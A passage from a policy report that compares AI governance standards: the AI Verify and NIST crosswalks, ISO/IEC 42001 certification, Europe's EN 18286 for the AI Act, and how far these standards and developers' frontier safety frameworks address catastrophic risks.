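A match in a crosswalk reflects a judgment that two items deal with related subjects, but one item may demand more than the other. For instance, the 2025 crosswalk links AI Verify process 9.4.1 to two actions under NIST's Manage 2.4. Under AI Verify, the company produces a manual on deactivating a model and a plan for telling the people affected. Under Manage 2.4, the organisation should have working mechanisms for switching off a system that misbehaves, and staff should understand their responsibilities. A company with a good but untested manual could answer yes in AI Verify and still fall short of the NIST outcome.

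A match also does not mean that one framework covers everything in the other. NIST says this on its list of crosswalks, and adds that listing one does not mean NIST endorses the other framework.

The crosswalks also do not create mutual recognition, an arrangement in which authorities agree to accept each other's assessments. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced in *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023) that the two countries had made their frameworks "interoperable". But no American agency or customer agreed to accept an AI Verify report in place of work under the NIST framework, and Singapore did not agree to the reverse. Because both frameworks are voluntary and neither leads to a certificate, there was little for the governments to recognise.

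### From an AI Verify report to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Consider a company that sells a customer service chatbot. It has completed the AI Verify checklist, kept the evidence and run the technical tests. A foreign customer now asks for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The company already has useful material, but it still needs to build a management system and show that it works:

1. It defines the scope of the certificate, meaning which products, offices and activities it covers. The AI Verify report may deal with just the chatbot, so the company may have to bring in other systems.
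2. Senior managers approve an AI policy, set objectives and assign responsibilities. The company can reuse the policy and the description of roles that it prepared for AI Verify.
3. The company adopts a regular method for assessing risks and effects on people, decides how to deal with them and selects its controls. AI Verify's risk assessment and test results are good starting material, but they may cover only one system at one point in time.
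4. It makes sure that staff are competent and that it keeps its documents under control. Training records from AI Verify can serve as evidence.
5. It carries out an internal audit, and senior managers review the results. AI Verify does call for reviewers who are independent of the people building the model, but they look at the AI system. The internal audit checks whether the company follows its own management procedures.
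6. It corrects any failures and shows that it keeps improving the management system.
7. It hires an outside certification body to audit all of this.

The ISO crosswalk helps mainly with the controls a company selects in the third step. The rest of the process comes largely from clauses 4 to 10, which the crosswalk does not cover. AI Verify has no pass mark, so a company can answer no to some questions and still have a complete report. An ISO auditor, however, can refuse to recommend certification if the company fails to meet a requirement.

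AI Verify is still a reasonable first step for a company that intends to become certified. It produces many of the policies, records and test results that an auditor would want, and it may reveal problems while they are cheap to fix. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, however, does not show that a company has run AI Verify's technical tests. Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* gives 17 February 2025 as the start of the country's scheme for the standard. The next section covers that scheme.

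### How the crosswalks could give Singapore influence

A crosswalk can make a small country's framework better known. AI Verify appears twice on NIST's list, beside documents from ISO, the OECD and the European Union, so an American compliance officer might first come across it there. The 2023 crosswalk was the first joint mapping either government had completed with another. AI Verify Foundation also lists a mapping to the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 group of wealthy democracies drew up for developers of advanced AI.

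If foreign companies and officials start to describe their own practices in AI Verify's terms, Singapore gains some influence over how people think about testing. Wael William Diab, the chair of SC 42, praised the ISO crosswalk in a comment that the AI Verify Foundation quotes on its website. In it, he describes the crosswalk as a sign of Singapore's support for global harmonisation and of how many countries now use ISO/IEC 42001, but he does not suggest that SC 42 should adopt anything from AI Verify.

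The benefit governments mention most is that the crosswalks save companies work. Singapore's ministry predicted in 2023 that the first one would reduce compliance costs. When the third came out, AI Verify Foundation repeated a minister's claim that it would help businesses meet their AI safety "obligations" in both countries, although neither framework imposes any. The crosswalks plausibly save some work, since a company can use the same training records or incident plan for more than one framework. The saving will be small for a company that needs to follow only one.

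The crosswalks may matter most to the officials who make them. IMDA and NIST staff had to go through both frameworks item by item and agree on what the items meant. The two governments announced plans for a joint AI governance group in October 2023, and they produced the second NIST crosswalk under a different American administration. In April 2026, during the SC 42 plenary week in Singapore, IMDA's Lee Wan Sie moderated a panel that included Jesse Dunietz of NIST, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange*. Such contacts help a country that needs allies for its proposals. It is hard to say how much the crosswalks contributed to them, because the two countries were also testing models together.

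### Who adapted to whom

The texts suggest that Singapore did most of the adapting. In 2023 NIST and IMDA matched six NIST categories with AI Verify items that had no published text yet. By 2025 AI Verify had passages on those subjects, several copied almost word for word from NIST. Item 9.12 is the clearest example. In one sentence, it takes the idea of an inventory of AI systems from NIST's Govern 1.6 and lists data, tooling, computing and human resources, the same types of resource as in ISO/IEC 42001's A.4 controls.

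There is no comparable example in the other direction. NIST published the AI RMF nine months before the first crosswalk, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 six months before the second, and NIST finished the Generative AI Profile before IMDA mapped it. The crosswalks therefore cannot have changed any of those editions.

AI Verify could have influenced the three texts earlier. Singapore launched it in May 2022, while NIST was still holding public working groups on its framework, and FPF reports that IMDA and NIST then began working together. Singapore was also a member of SC 42 while it was drafting ISO/IEC 42001. But no passage in any of the three texts is publicly credited to AI Verify.

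There are also no public figures for how many companies have used any of the four crosswalks, and no published case in which a company measured the time or money a crosswalk saved. The companies that attended a business roundtable alongside the 2023 announcement, including Google, OpenAI and Grab, supported more cooperation on common frameworks. This shows demand for such cooperation, but not that the crosswalk met that demand.

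Singapore is not the only country to have mapped its work to NIST's framework. Japan's AI institute worked with NIST on a comparison of terminology in April 2024 and one of concepts that September. Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association provided a crosswalk between NIST's framework and a Korean guidebook in December 2024. NIST's list also includes the Indian-led standard ISO/IEC 5339, one of two SC 42 standards that INCITS, which runs the American mirror committee, mapped to the framework.

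On this evidence, the crosswalks mainly align Singapore with larger powers. This may still be worthwhile for a small trading country, because local companies that use AI Verify learn ideas their foreign customers already know. Singapore has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, as IMDA and EnterpriseSG note, so it does not treat AI Verify as a rival to the international standard.

A crosswalk does not change the other framework's text. A new SC 42 project such as ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 is a much more direct route to influence, because it lets Singapore propose wording that other countries then debate and vote on. The crosswalks could still help when the larger frameworks are revised. ISO/IEC 42001 is due for its first review by the end of 2028, and Singapore could use its crosswalk to point out subjects that AI Verify covers in more detail. If a revised edition added one of those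 subjects, and the committee's records showed that Singapore had proposed it, that would be the first clear evidence of AI Verify influencing a larger framework.

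## Why would a company follow a standard that no law requires?

A company usually follows a voluntary standard because a customer or a government gives it a reason to. Certification is the most developed mechanism for getting companies to follow ISO/IEC 42001. The standard's links to the law are much weaker, and in the European Union a different standard now has legal backing.

### How a voluntary document gains force

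National adoption gives a standard official standing in a country but doesn't oblige anyone to use it. Standards Australia sells its edition of ISO/IEC 42001 and has partnered with the Australian National University on an online course about it. Adoption can also spread a text quickly. In 2026 CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, made ISO/IEC 42001 a European Standard, and their rules govern how members adopt such standards nationally. An Estonian edition took effect on 1 April, and Germany's DIN (2026) followed with one in August. The catalogue entry from Estonia's standards body, EVS (2026), lists no related directives or regulations.

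Customers can also require a standard in a contract. Dhiman lists market pressure, contractual pressure and accredited certification as the means of enforcing ISO/IEC 42001. Most contracts are private, so documented cases of suppliers losing business because they had no certificate are hard to find. Microsoft promotes its certificates to customers, presumably because it expects some of them to care.

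A legislature can reward companies for following a standard without making it compulsory. Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, let a company accused of violating it use compliance with either ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST AI RMF as part of an affirmative defence. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026, and no company is known to have relied on that defence in court. American agencies also refer to the NIST AI RMF, their own government's framework, according to Dhiman.

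Courts may use a standard to decide whether a company took reasonable care. In a negligence case, they usually ask what a careful company would have done, and a published standard is convenient evidence of that. But following common practice is not always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, the court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though carrying one was not yet general practice.

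This route is still theoretical for AI, as no court is publicly known to have used ISO/IEC 42001 to judge an AI developer's conduct. If one did, a certificate could also hurt the company that held it. For example, a claimant could show that the company had written a procedure for investigating complaints and then ignored it.

Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must base their technical regulations on international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. Peru used this rule to challenge a European Union law that allowed only one species of canned fish to be called "sardines". An international food standard let sellers use the name for other species with a suitable description. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the EU should have based its law on that standard.

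No known WTO dispute has concerned an AI standard, and it is unclear whether the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade would apply to ISO/IEC 42001. The agreement covers goods, while a chatbot sold over the internet may count as a service. It also deals with a product's characteristics and how the product is made, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 deals with how an organisation is managed. A standard for testing AI inside a medical device or a car would fit the agreement more easily.

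### Who checks whom

Certification starts with a scope statement, in which the organisation describes the activities it wants the certificate to cover. *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, includes a sample statement that covers a fictional company's role as a provider of AI services and products. A company could also limit the scope to a single product and leave out its research division. Limiting the scope this way is normal for management standards, but customers need to read the scope before they rely on the certificate.

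An outside certification body then audits everything within the scope. Its auditors interview staff, read documents and may test systems to see whether the company's procedures work in practice. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year. The company pays for these audits, so the certification body has a commercial reason to keep its client happy.

Accreditation is meant to limit that problem. An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. In Singapore, the Singapore Accreditation Council does this, and it opened its ISO/IEC 42001 programme in February 2025. It assesses certification bodies against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which contains the general rules for auditing management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for auditing AI management systems.

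ISO/IEC 42006 was still a final draft when the programme opened. Singapore used the draft and promised to switch to the published version, which came out later in 2025. This let certification bodies apply a few months earlier, at the risk of small changes to the rules.

Enterprise Singapore, the country's national body in ISO, also manages the Singapore Accreditation Council. The same agency can help write a standard and oversee the system that checks who follows it. A small exporting country has good reason to build such a system at home, because its firms can hire a local auditor. How much this helps them abroad depends on whether foreign customers trust Singapore's accreditation.

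The council examines the auditors, and the auditors examine the management system. The company remains responsible for testing its models, so accreditation does not add another check of the AI itself.

### Which AI developers have certificates?

Microsoft has certificates for several specific services. One covers Azure AI Foundry Models, which gives customers access to models from OpenAI and others, and Security Copilot, an assistant for cybersecurity staff. In its announcement, Microsoft presents the certificate as a sign that these products "prioritize responsible innovation" and have been independently validated. Microsoft also lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat version as in scope.

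An auditor can confirm that Microsoft has a working system for managing the AI services it sells. Those services include OpenAI models, which Microsoft did not train, so its certificate provides little information about how OpenAI trained those models or decided that they were ready for release.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had gained accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001. It is less clear whether OpenAI is certified. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists three security and privacy audit programmes for its enterprise products, but not ISO/IEC 42001. However, StackPosture, an anonymous website that tracks suppliers' certificates, listed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for OpenAI as verified that June. OpenAI may have a certificate that its enterprise page leaves out, or the tracker may be wrong.

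Even a certificate covering a developer's whole business would leave important things unexamined. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require any particular test of a model, so an auditor mainly checks whether the company assessed a risk, who approved the decision and whether staff followed the procedure. The audit may not reveal a poor method for measuring the risk if the company has documented it well. A developer may also release several models between the auditor's annual visits.

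### Does certification change what companies do?

There is little public data on how widely ISO/IEC 42001 has been adopted. Dhiman describes it as the de facto standard for certifying how well an organisation governs its AI, but doesn't give the number of certificates issued. The Singapore Accreditation Council did not say in its announcement how many certification bodies it expected to apply. National editions of the standard, accreditation programmes and the certificates held by large suppliers show that a market exists, but not how large it is.

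There is also no good public evidence that certification makes a company's AI safer. It could help, because a company has to correct the failures that auditors find and knows the auditors will return in a year. But careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, so a simple comparison with uncertified companies would be misleading. A better study would follow similar companies over several years and compare how often they had incidents or delayed a release because of a safety concern.

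Independent checks of AI products themselves seem uncommon. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites an index of 30 AI agent products in which fewer than 10% of developers reported an external safety evaluation. The figure does not separate certified companies from others, but it suggests that a customer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should not assume that an outsider has also tested the product.

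### Why Europe wrote its own standard

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Article 17 requires the companies that provide these systems to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for ensuring that their products comply with the law. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, but the EU decided that it was not suitable for meeting this requirement.

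The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act on ten subjects, including risk management, data, human oversight and quality management. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, is writing them. If the Commission finds that a finished standard matches the law, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity". The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this means the authorities have to prove that the provider has not complied. Few things give a company a stronger reason to follow a standard, though it is still voluntary because a provider can demonstrate compliance in another way.

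EN 18286, called prEN 18286 in draft, is the quality management standard for the EU AI Act. It was the first standard for the act to be ready, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

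| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by | SC 42 | JTC 21, the European committee |
| Intended for | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Organisations that provide AI systems |
| Main concern | The organisation's objectives and responsible use of AI | Compliance with the AI Act, including protection of people outside the company |
| Usual result | A certificate | A presumption of conformity with Article 17 |

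Nannini and colleagues argue that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risks to the organisation, while the European standard manages risks to people outside it. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the JRC, the Commission's research service, makes a similar criticism of ISO and IEC's AI work as a whole and argues that standards for the act must put the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals first.

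A company whose software ranks job applicants faces the risk that a rejected applicant will sue. If few applicants ever learn why they were rejected, the company might rate that risk as low. The applicants risk being turned down unfairly, which harms them just as much if nobody sues. A company that looks only at its own risk could reasonably spend very little on the problem, but the AI Act requires it to deal with the harm to applicants.

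The contrast is slightly overstated, because ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for an assessment of how AI systems affect individuals, groups and society. An auditor could ask the company in the example to show that it had considered rejected applicants. But the company would still decide for itself how much harm is acceptable, whereas EN 18286 ties the management system to the AI Act's specific duties, including monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

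This choice delayed Europe's duties for high-risk AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them, says that late standards had helped make compliance more burdensome than expected. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems such as recruitment software and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies therefore have more than a year to apply EN 18286 before Article 17 binds them.

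### What this does to the value of influence in SC 42

For middle powers, the European decision is the strongest evidence that a success in SC 42 may matter less than it seems to. Singapore, India and Australia can vote in SC 42 but are not members of CEN or CENELEC. If an Indian company sells recruitment software in Europe, India had no vote on the standard that has legal backing there. The company could also use the European standard everywhere, since running one system is cheaper than running two.

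The WTO rule offers limited help. A country could argue that Europe should have used ISO/IEC 42001 as its basis, but the Commission already says it prefers international standards and asks for new ones only where the existing texts do not match the law. This reason is close to the exception in the WTO agreement.

The best reply to the pessimistic view is that European drafters still use SC 42's work. JTC 21's scope includes considering SC 42's documents for adoption, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. By July 2026, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more. The data sheet does not specify how many of these came from SC 42, and a count would not show their relative importance.

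The division of labour is more informative. Nannini and colleagues list seven main standards for the AI Act, based on drafts from January 2026, and all seven are European texts. They also list four supporting standards, which provide more detailed methods. Three of those come from SC 42:

- ISO/IEC 24970, on logging what an AI system does
- ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating systems that process human language
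- ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring performance in tasks such as classification

Europe has therefore handled the main legal requirements itself and taken much of the technical detail from SC 42. A country that wants Europe to use its work has a better chance with a precise testing or measurement method than with another general management standard. The JRC thought even ISO/IEC 42001 had some clauses worth referring to, and it described SC 42's transparency work as a possible basis for a European text.

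The JRC points out that a text containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. This is a problem for India's project on generative AI output, ISO/IEC 25590, because its title begins with "Guidance". European drafters could borrow ideas from it, but a company could not use it alone to show that it had met the law.

Europe also invests in the international committees through StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts for work in standards organisations, including help with taking leadership roles. These experts cover all of information technology, so only some work on AI. Still, a middle power that sends a few volunteers to SC 42 is competing with a bloc that can shape the international text and then decide whether to adopt it.

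The European process has drawn more public scrutiny because its standards have legal force. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the AI standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Without recent public records from SC 42, outsiders can't easily trace a European requirement back to a country that first proposed it there.

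Singapore's testing project may be better placed than most because it is meant to work alongside ISO/IEC 23282, one of the three SC 42 texts on the European list. But Singapore's document will be a Technical Specification, and only a full European Standard can give a presumption of conformity. Singapore would therefore need European drafters to refer to its document or turn its methods into a European standard.

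## Do these standards cover catastrophic risks from frontier AI?

These standards cover catastrophic risks only in general terms. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 has to deal with any unacceptable risk it finds, but no SC 42 standard specifies a dangerous capability to look for, a test to run or a result that should stop a release. AI Verify and its American counterpart on generative AI list weapons and cyberattacks as risks, but they leave the tests and limits to the company. The most specific rules are in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies in which developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them.

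Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Catastrophic risks are risks of very large-scale harm, for example from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, enables a major cyberattack or escapes its developer's control.

### What the three ISO/IEC standards contain

To manage such a risk, a developer has to identify the dangerous capabilities a model might have and test for them. It has to set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that trigger action, and apply safeguards strong enough for the threshold the model has reached. It must protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. It also has to control how its staff use the model, decide in advance what would make it halt development or deployment, and report incidents.

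ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, while ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, contain only guidance. NIST notes in a crosswalk that ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, has the same structure as ISO 31000, a general risk management standard.

| What a developer needs | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify dangerous capabilities | Requires a risk assessment, lists no such capabilities | Recommends looking for risk sources, events and consequences | Recommends describing capabilities and foreseeable misuse |
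| Test for them | Includes a control on testing, no particular test | Recommends estimating likelihood and consequences, no particular test | No particular test |
| Thresholds | Requires the organisation to set its own risk criteria | Recommends the same | Recommends that the organisation set its own thresholds for sensitive uses |
| Matching safeguards | Requires treatment of unacceptable risks, organisation chooses how | Recommends a treatment plan | Leaves treatment mainly to the wider risk process |
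| Security of weights | No specific control | Weights could count as an asset to identify | Nothing specific |
| Use inside the company | Controls on responsible use can apply | General guidance only | An assessment can include internal use |
| Conditions for halting | None fixed | None fixed, though stopping is one way to treat a risk | An approval process, no fixed conditions |
| Incident reporting | A control on telling users about incidents | Nothing explicit | Nothing specific |

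The controls in this table come from Annex A, so none is compulsory for every organisation.

The examples in these standards are mostly about ordinary failures. Dhiman cites two entries from the annex on sources of AI risk in ISO/IEC 42001, model drift (a model becoming less accurate as conditions change) and lack of explainability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar list in ISO/IEC 23894, which includes complex surroundings, hardware problems and technology that is not ready for its intended use. The paper describes both standards as mainly about narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited task.

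ISO/IEC 42005 comes closer to addressing weapons because it covers unintended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a developer that follows it should consider what a malicious user might ask for. But NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, which uses a draft of the standard, lists no clause matching any of the four categories under Manage or the category on choosing suitable methods and metrics. An assessment under ISO/IEC 42005 can therefore describe a catastrophe in detail without determining how to measure the risk or prevent it.

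### AI Verify, the NIST profile and the developers' own frameworks

AI Verify and the NIST profile are more specific. The details in the next table come from AI Verify's checklist, *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, and NIST's Generative AI Profile, published as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024).

The last column covers the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares these frameworks with international standards.

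| What a developer needs | AI Verify | Generative AI Profile | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify dangerous capabilities | Lists weapons and cyber misuse | Lists weapons and cyberattacks among 12 risk areas | Usually weapons, cyberattacks and AI research |
| Test for them | Tests for false and toxic output, no set test for weapons | Recommends a test plan before development | Evaluations of dangerous capabilities |
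| Thresholds | The company decides which scores are acceptable | Recommends minimum thresholds, sets none | Mostly descriptions in words, which each developer writes |
| Matching safeguards | Filters, moderation and a safeguard plan | Recommends risk tiers, no fixed safeguards for each | Often a set of safeguards for each threshold |
| Security of weights | General protection for models and data | Recommends assessing the risk of theft or exposure | Security measures, in some cases for each threshold |
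| Use inside the company | Access controls | Recommends considering internal use | Partial |
| Conditions for halting | A plan to halt if risk is unacceptable | The same | Some include stopping development as an outcome |
| Incident reporting | Response plans, with reports to authorities on cyber incidents | Recommends minimum contents for a report | Procedures in some frameworks |

Between them, AI Verify and the NIST profile cover most of the eight subjects, but neither sets a level of capability at which a company has to act.

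### How specific is the advice on weapons?

The first risk area in the Generative AI Profile is "CBRN information or capabilities", which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and other dangerous materials. When NIST published the profile in July 2024, it cited research in which language models gave would-be attackers little help beyond what a search engine could. An attacker would still need expertise, materials and facilities. NIST was more concerned about specialised AI tools for designing biological and chemical agents, which might help attackers more than a chatbot could. It recommended continued monitoring.

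That assessment applied to the models of the time. NIST also limited the profile to risks with existing evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. None of the 12 areas is about a model escaping human control. This was defensible for a document meant for ordinary companies in 2024, but such a list needs frequent updates to keep up with frontier models.

The next table shows which AI Verify items the May 2025 crosswalk from IMDA and NIST maps to six actions relevant to weapons or cyberattacks.

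| NIST action | AI Verify item | How the two compare |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-003: before developing highly capable models, plan tests for weapons and cyber misuse and a response | Safety 4.4.1, on monitoring risks | AI Verify calls for the assessment before deployment, with no response policy |
| GV-1.3-002: set minimum thresholds for approving deployment | Safety 4.3.1, on risk assessment, and Security 5.12.1, on updates | Neither item includes a minimum threshold |
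| GV-1.3-007: plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk | Safety 4.3.1 | Close match |
| MS-2.6-002: check training data for weapons information and other harmful content | Safety 4.8.1, on harmful content | AI Verify concentrates on the model's output |
| MS-2.6-006: verify that the system properly handles requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks | Security 5.10.1 and 5.11.1, on monitoring inputs and outputs | Monitoring replaces a check of how the system responds |
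| MS-2.7-001: assess threats such as theft or exposure of model weights | Security 5.2.1, on threats, and 5.6.1, on the development environment | General security work, no specific item on weights |

The first row matters most because a dangerous model can do harm before its release if someone steals the weights or an employee misuses it. A developer that follows the NIST action plans its tests before it builds the model, but under AI Verify it can wait until the model is nearly ready for customers.

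The reference to weapons is also easy to miss in AI Verify. The main process in item 4.4.1 is to have someone who knows the intended use review the model after deployment. Weapons and cyber misuse appear in one line of the evidence the company should keep. A company could answer yes with only a short memo concluding that misuse was unlikely. AI Verify's main safety test, item 4.1.1, gives hallucination and toxicity as its examples. A company could add a test on biology, but the item contains no instruction to do so.

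AI Verify's wording on weapons probably came from NIST, like several other passages in the 2025 edition. If so, Singapore took this part of its coverage of catastrophic risk from the United States and didn't introduce it to the international discussion.

### What the developers' frameworks add

Frontier safety frameworks developed largely outside ISO and IEC. South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted a summit in Seoul in May 2024 at which a group of AI companies promised to publish such frameworks. Two countries other than the United States and China therefore helped establish these documents through diplomacy, while SC 42 was working on more general standards.

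A typical framework starts with a short list of dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each one, the developer describes a capability that would make the model much more dangerous, then tests whether the model has it. If it does, the developer applies stronger safeguards or holds back the release.

The 2025 comparison by Ziosi and colleagues came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Contributors from other organisations included an employee of the Standards Council of Canada, the country's national body in ISO. The researchers compared the five developers' frameworks with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and two safety documents at each stage of risk management, from assigning responsibility to treating risks. They left out ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers an organisation's management as a whole.

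They found several useful practices in the frameworks that are rare or absent in the standards:

- early warning signs that trigger a deeper evaluation
- tests by outsiders
- channels for reporting serious incidents
- staged release and filters against misuse

The standards were better than the frameworks at explaining what a risk is and how to judge it. In risk management, a developer estimates how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The frameworks mostly use capability as a substitute and rarely explain how a test result translates into likelihood or severity, so it is unclear whether a "high" level for cyberattacks is as dangerous as a "high" level for biological weapons. The frameworks also focus on dangers that the developer has already listed, whereas a company that follows ISO 31000 should search widely for risks and record how uncertain it is.

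Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI combine the two approaches. Developers would keep their specific tests and triggers but also justify each threshold, link it to a level of risk, and assess the danger that remains after safeguards. The researchers worked from published documents, so developers may do some of this in private.

Two months later, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave a harsher assessment. It scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which drew on practice in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%. The result depends on the choice of criteria and weights, and a new industry was likely to compare badly with aviation. Even so, a framework can be far more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 and still fall well short of what other dangerous industries do.

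The two approaches are beginning to merge. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It draws mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its sections on identifying, analysing and accepting risk would be familiar to ISO 31000 users.

### One dangerous model, two processes

Suppose a developer has trained a model, and early results suggest that it could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer would go through these steps:

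1. It checks whether the model falls within the scope of its management system. If the scope covers only its commercial services, an unreleased research model may be outside it.
2. It applies the risk criteria it has set for itself. These might rule out any serious increase in the danger of a pandemic, or they might not mention one.
3. It assesses the possible consequences for the company, individuals and society, and how likely they are. It can hire biologists to test the model or rely on its own staff's judgement.
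4. If the risk is unacceptable under its criteria, it chooses a treatment, such as filters, restricted access or cancelling the release. It compares its choice with the controls in Annex A. None of them is specific to weapons, so it may have to add its own.
5. Managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.
6. At the next audit, the auditor checks the records and whether staff followed the plan.

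An auditor could object if the developer had rated the risk unacceptable and then done nothing. The auditor would find it much harder to object to a weak criterion or an easy test, because the standard contains no stricter one to cite.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 version, set out a more definite route:

1. Anthropic first checked whether the new model was notably more capable than earlier ones. If so, it carried out a fuller assessment.
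2. It tested the model against a written threshold, which was whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons.
3. If Anthropic could not show that the model was below the threshold, it could do more tests or move to the next of its AI Safety Levels, which had stricter rules for security and deployment.
4. It asked internal and external experts to comment on its report about the model's capabilities.
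5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the measures were sufficient, and shared their plans with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

Anthropic first used the stricter level in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not confirmed that the model had reached the weapons threshold, but could not rule it out. Anthropic had announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification four months earlier, but the threshold that led to the stronger safeguards came from its own policy.

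The policy had its own weaknesses. Anthropic wrote the threshold, judged the results and could revise the policy. Other developers used different terms and levels for the same danger, so outsiders could not easily tell which company was the most cautious. Meta, for instance, used its thresholds to decide whether to stop development, withhold a model or release it.

A developer could combine the two systems by adopting its capability thresholds as its risk criteria under ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor would then have specific commitments to check, such as whether the developer had run the promised tests and whether the right managers had seen the results before release. The auditor would still need expertise in biology or cybersecurity to judge the tests themselves.

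### Is a standard for every risk enough?

Defenders of general standards can argue that ISO/IEC 42001 already covers catastrophic risks because it covers all risks. An organisation has to assess the consequences of its AI for individuals and society, and a pandemic would be among the worst. If the risk is unacceptable under the organisation's criteria, it must treat the risk or it could lose its certificate. On this view, a separate clause on biological weapons would add little.

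A general text is also less likely to become outdated. Experts need years to revise an international standard, so a list of dangers could be out of date before publication. NIST's 2024 profile contains nothing on loss of control, but a company that followed ISO/IEC 42001 properly would have to consider that danger as soon as it had reason to think its models posed it.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, provides some support for this view. It applies to both thermometers and pacemakers, and lets manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

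But medical device makers also answer to regulators and follow more detailed standards for particular products. Other dangerous industries also have numerical limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. No SC 42 standard sets a comparable limit for frontier AI, and Singapore's planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, will not either, since it sets no numerical minimums for testing.

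Without an outside limit on acceptable risk, a company's choice of method can make a catastrophe look minor. Suppose a company rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiplies the two and acts to reduce every risk that scores 8 or more. False answers from its chatbot are very likely but only mildly harmful, so they score 5 × 2 = 10. An engineered pandemic is very unlikely but as severe as the scale allows, so it scores 1 × 5 = 5. The company therefore acts to reduce the false answers and accepts the risk of a pandemic.

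The scale doesn't show how bad the worst case is. If a pandemic had a one in 100,000 chance each year and would kill ten million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. A careful company would address this by requiring action on every risk with the highest severity, however unlikely. ISO/IEC 42001 permits companies to use the scale with or without such a rule.

The general argument also depends on the company noticing the danger. A developer without biologists might honestly conclude that its model is harmless, and an audit might not reveal the mistake.

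A general standard can therefore make a company manage a catastrophic risk that it already recognises and takes seriously. It does much less about companies that overlook the risk or find it acceptable, though they need an outside standard most.

### Which gaps could a standards committee fill?

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* helps to separate gaps that a committee could fill now from those that need more research. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and sorted the unresolved problems into three types. In the first, researchers do not yet agree on the science. In the second, frontier AI practice conflicts with established risk management. In the third, there is agreement on what to do, but companies do not do it well. The paper does not propose solutions or claim that its list is complete.

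The paper lists ten problems at the planning stage, where an organisation sets its scope, objectives and criteria. It classes five as conflicts with established practice, five as problems of implementation, and none as a lack of scientific agreement. One of the ten is how to define an acceptable level of risk in a way that relates to actual harm, and the paper includes standards bodies among those who should work on it.

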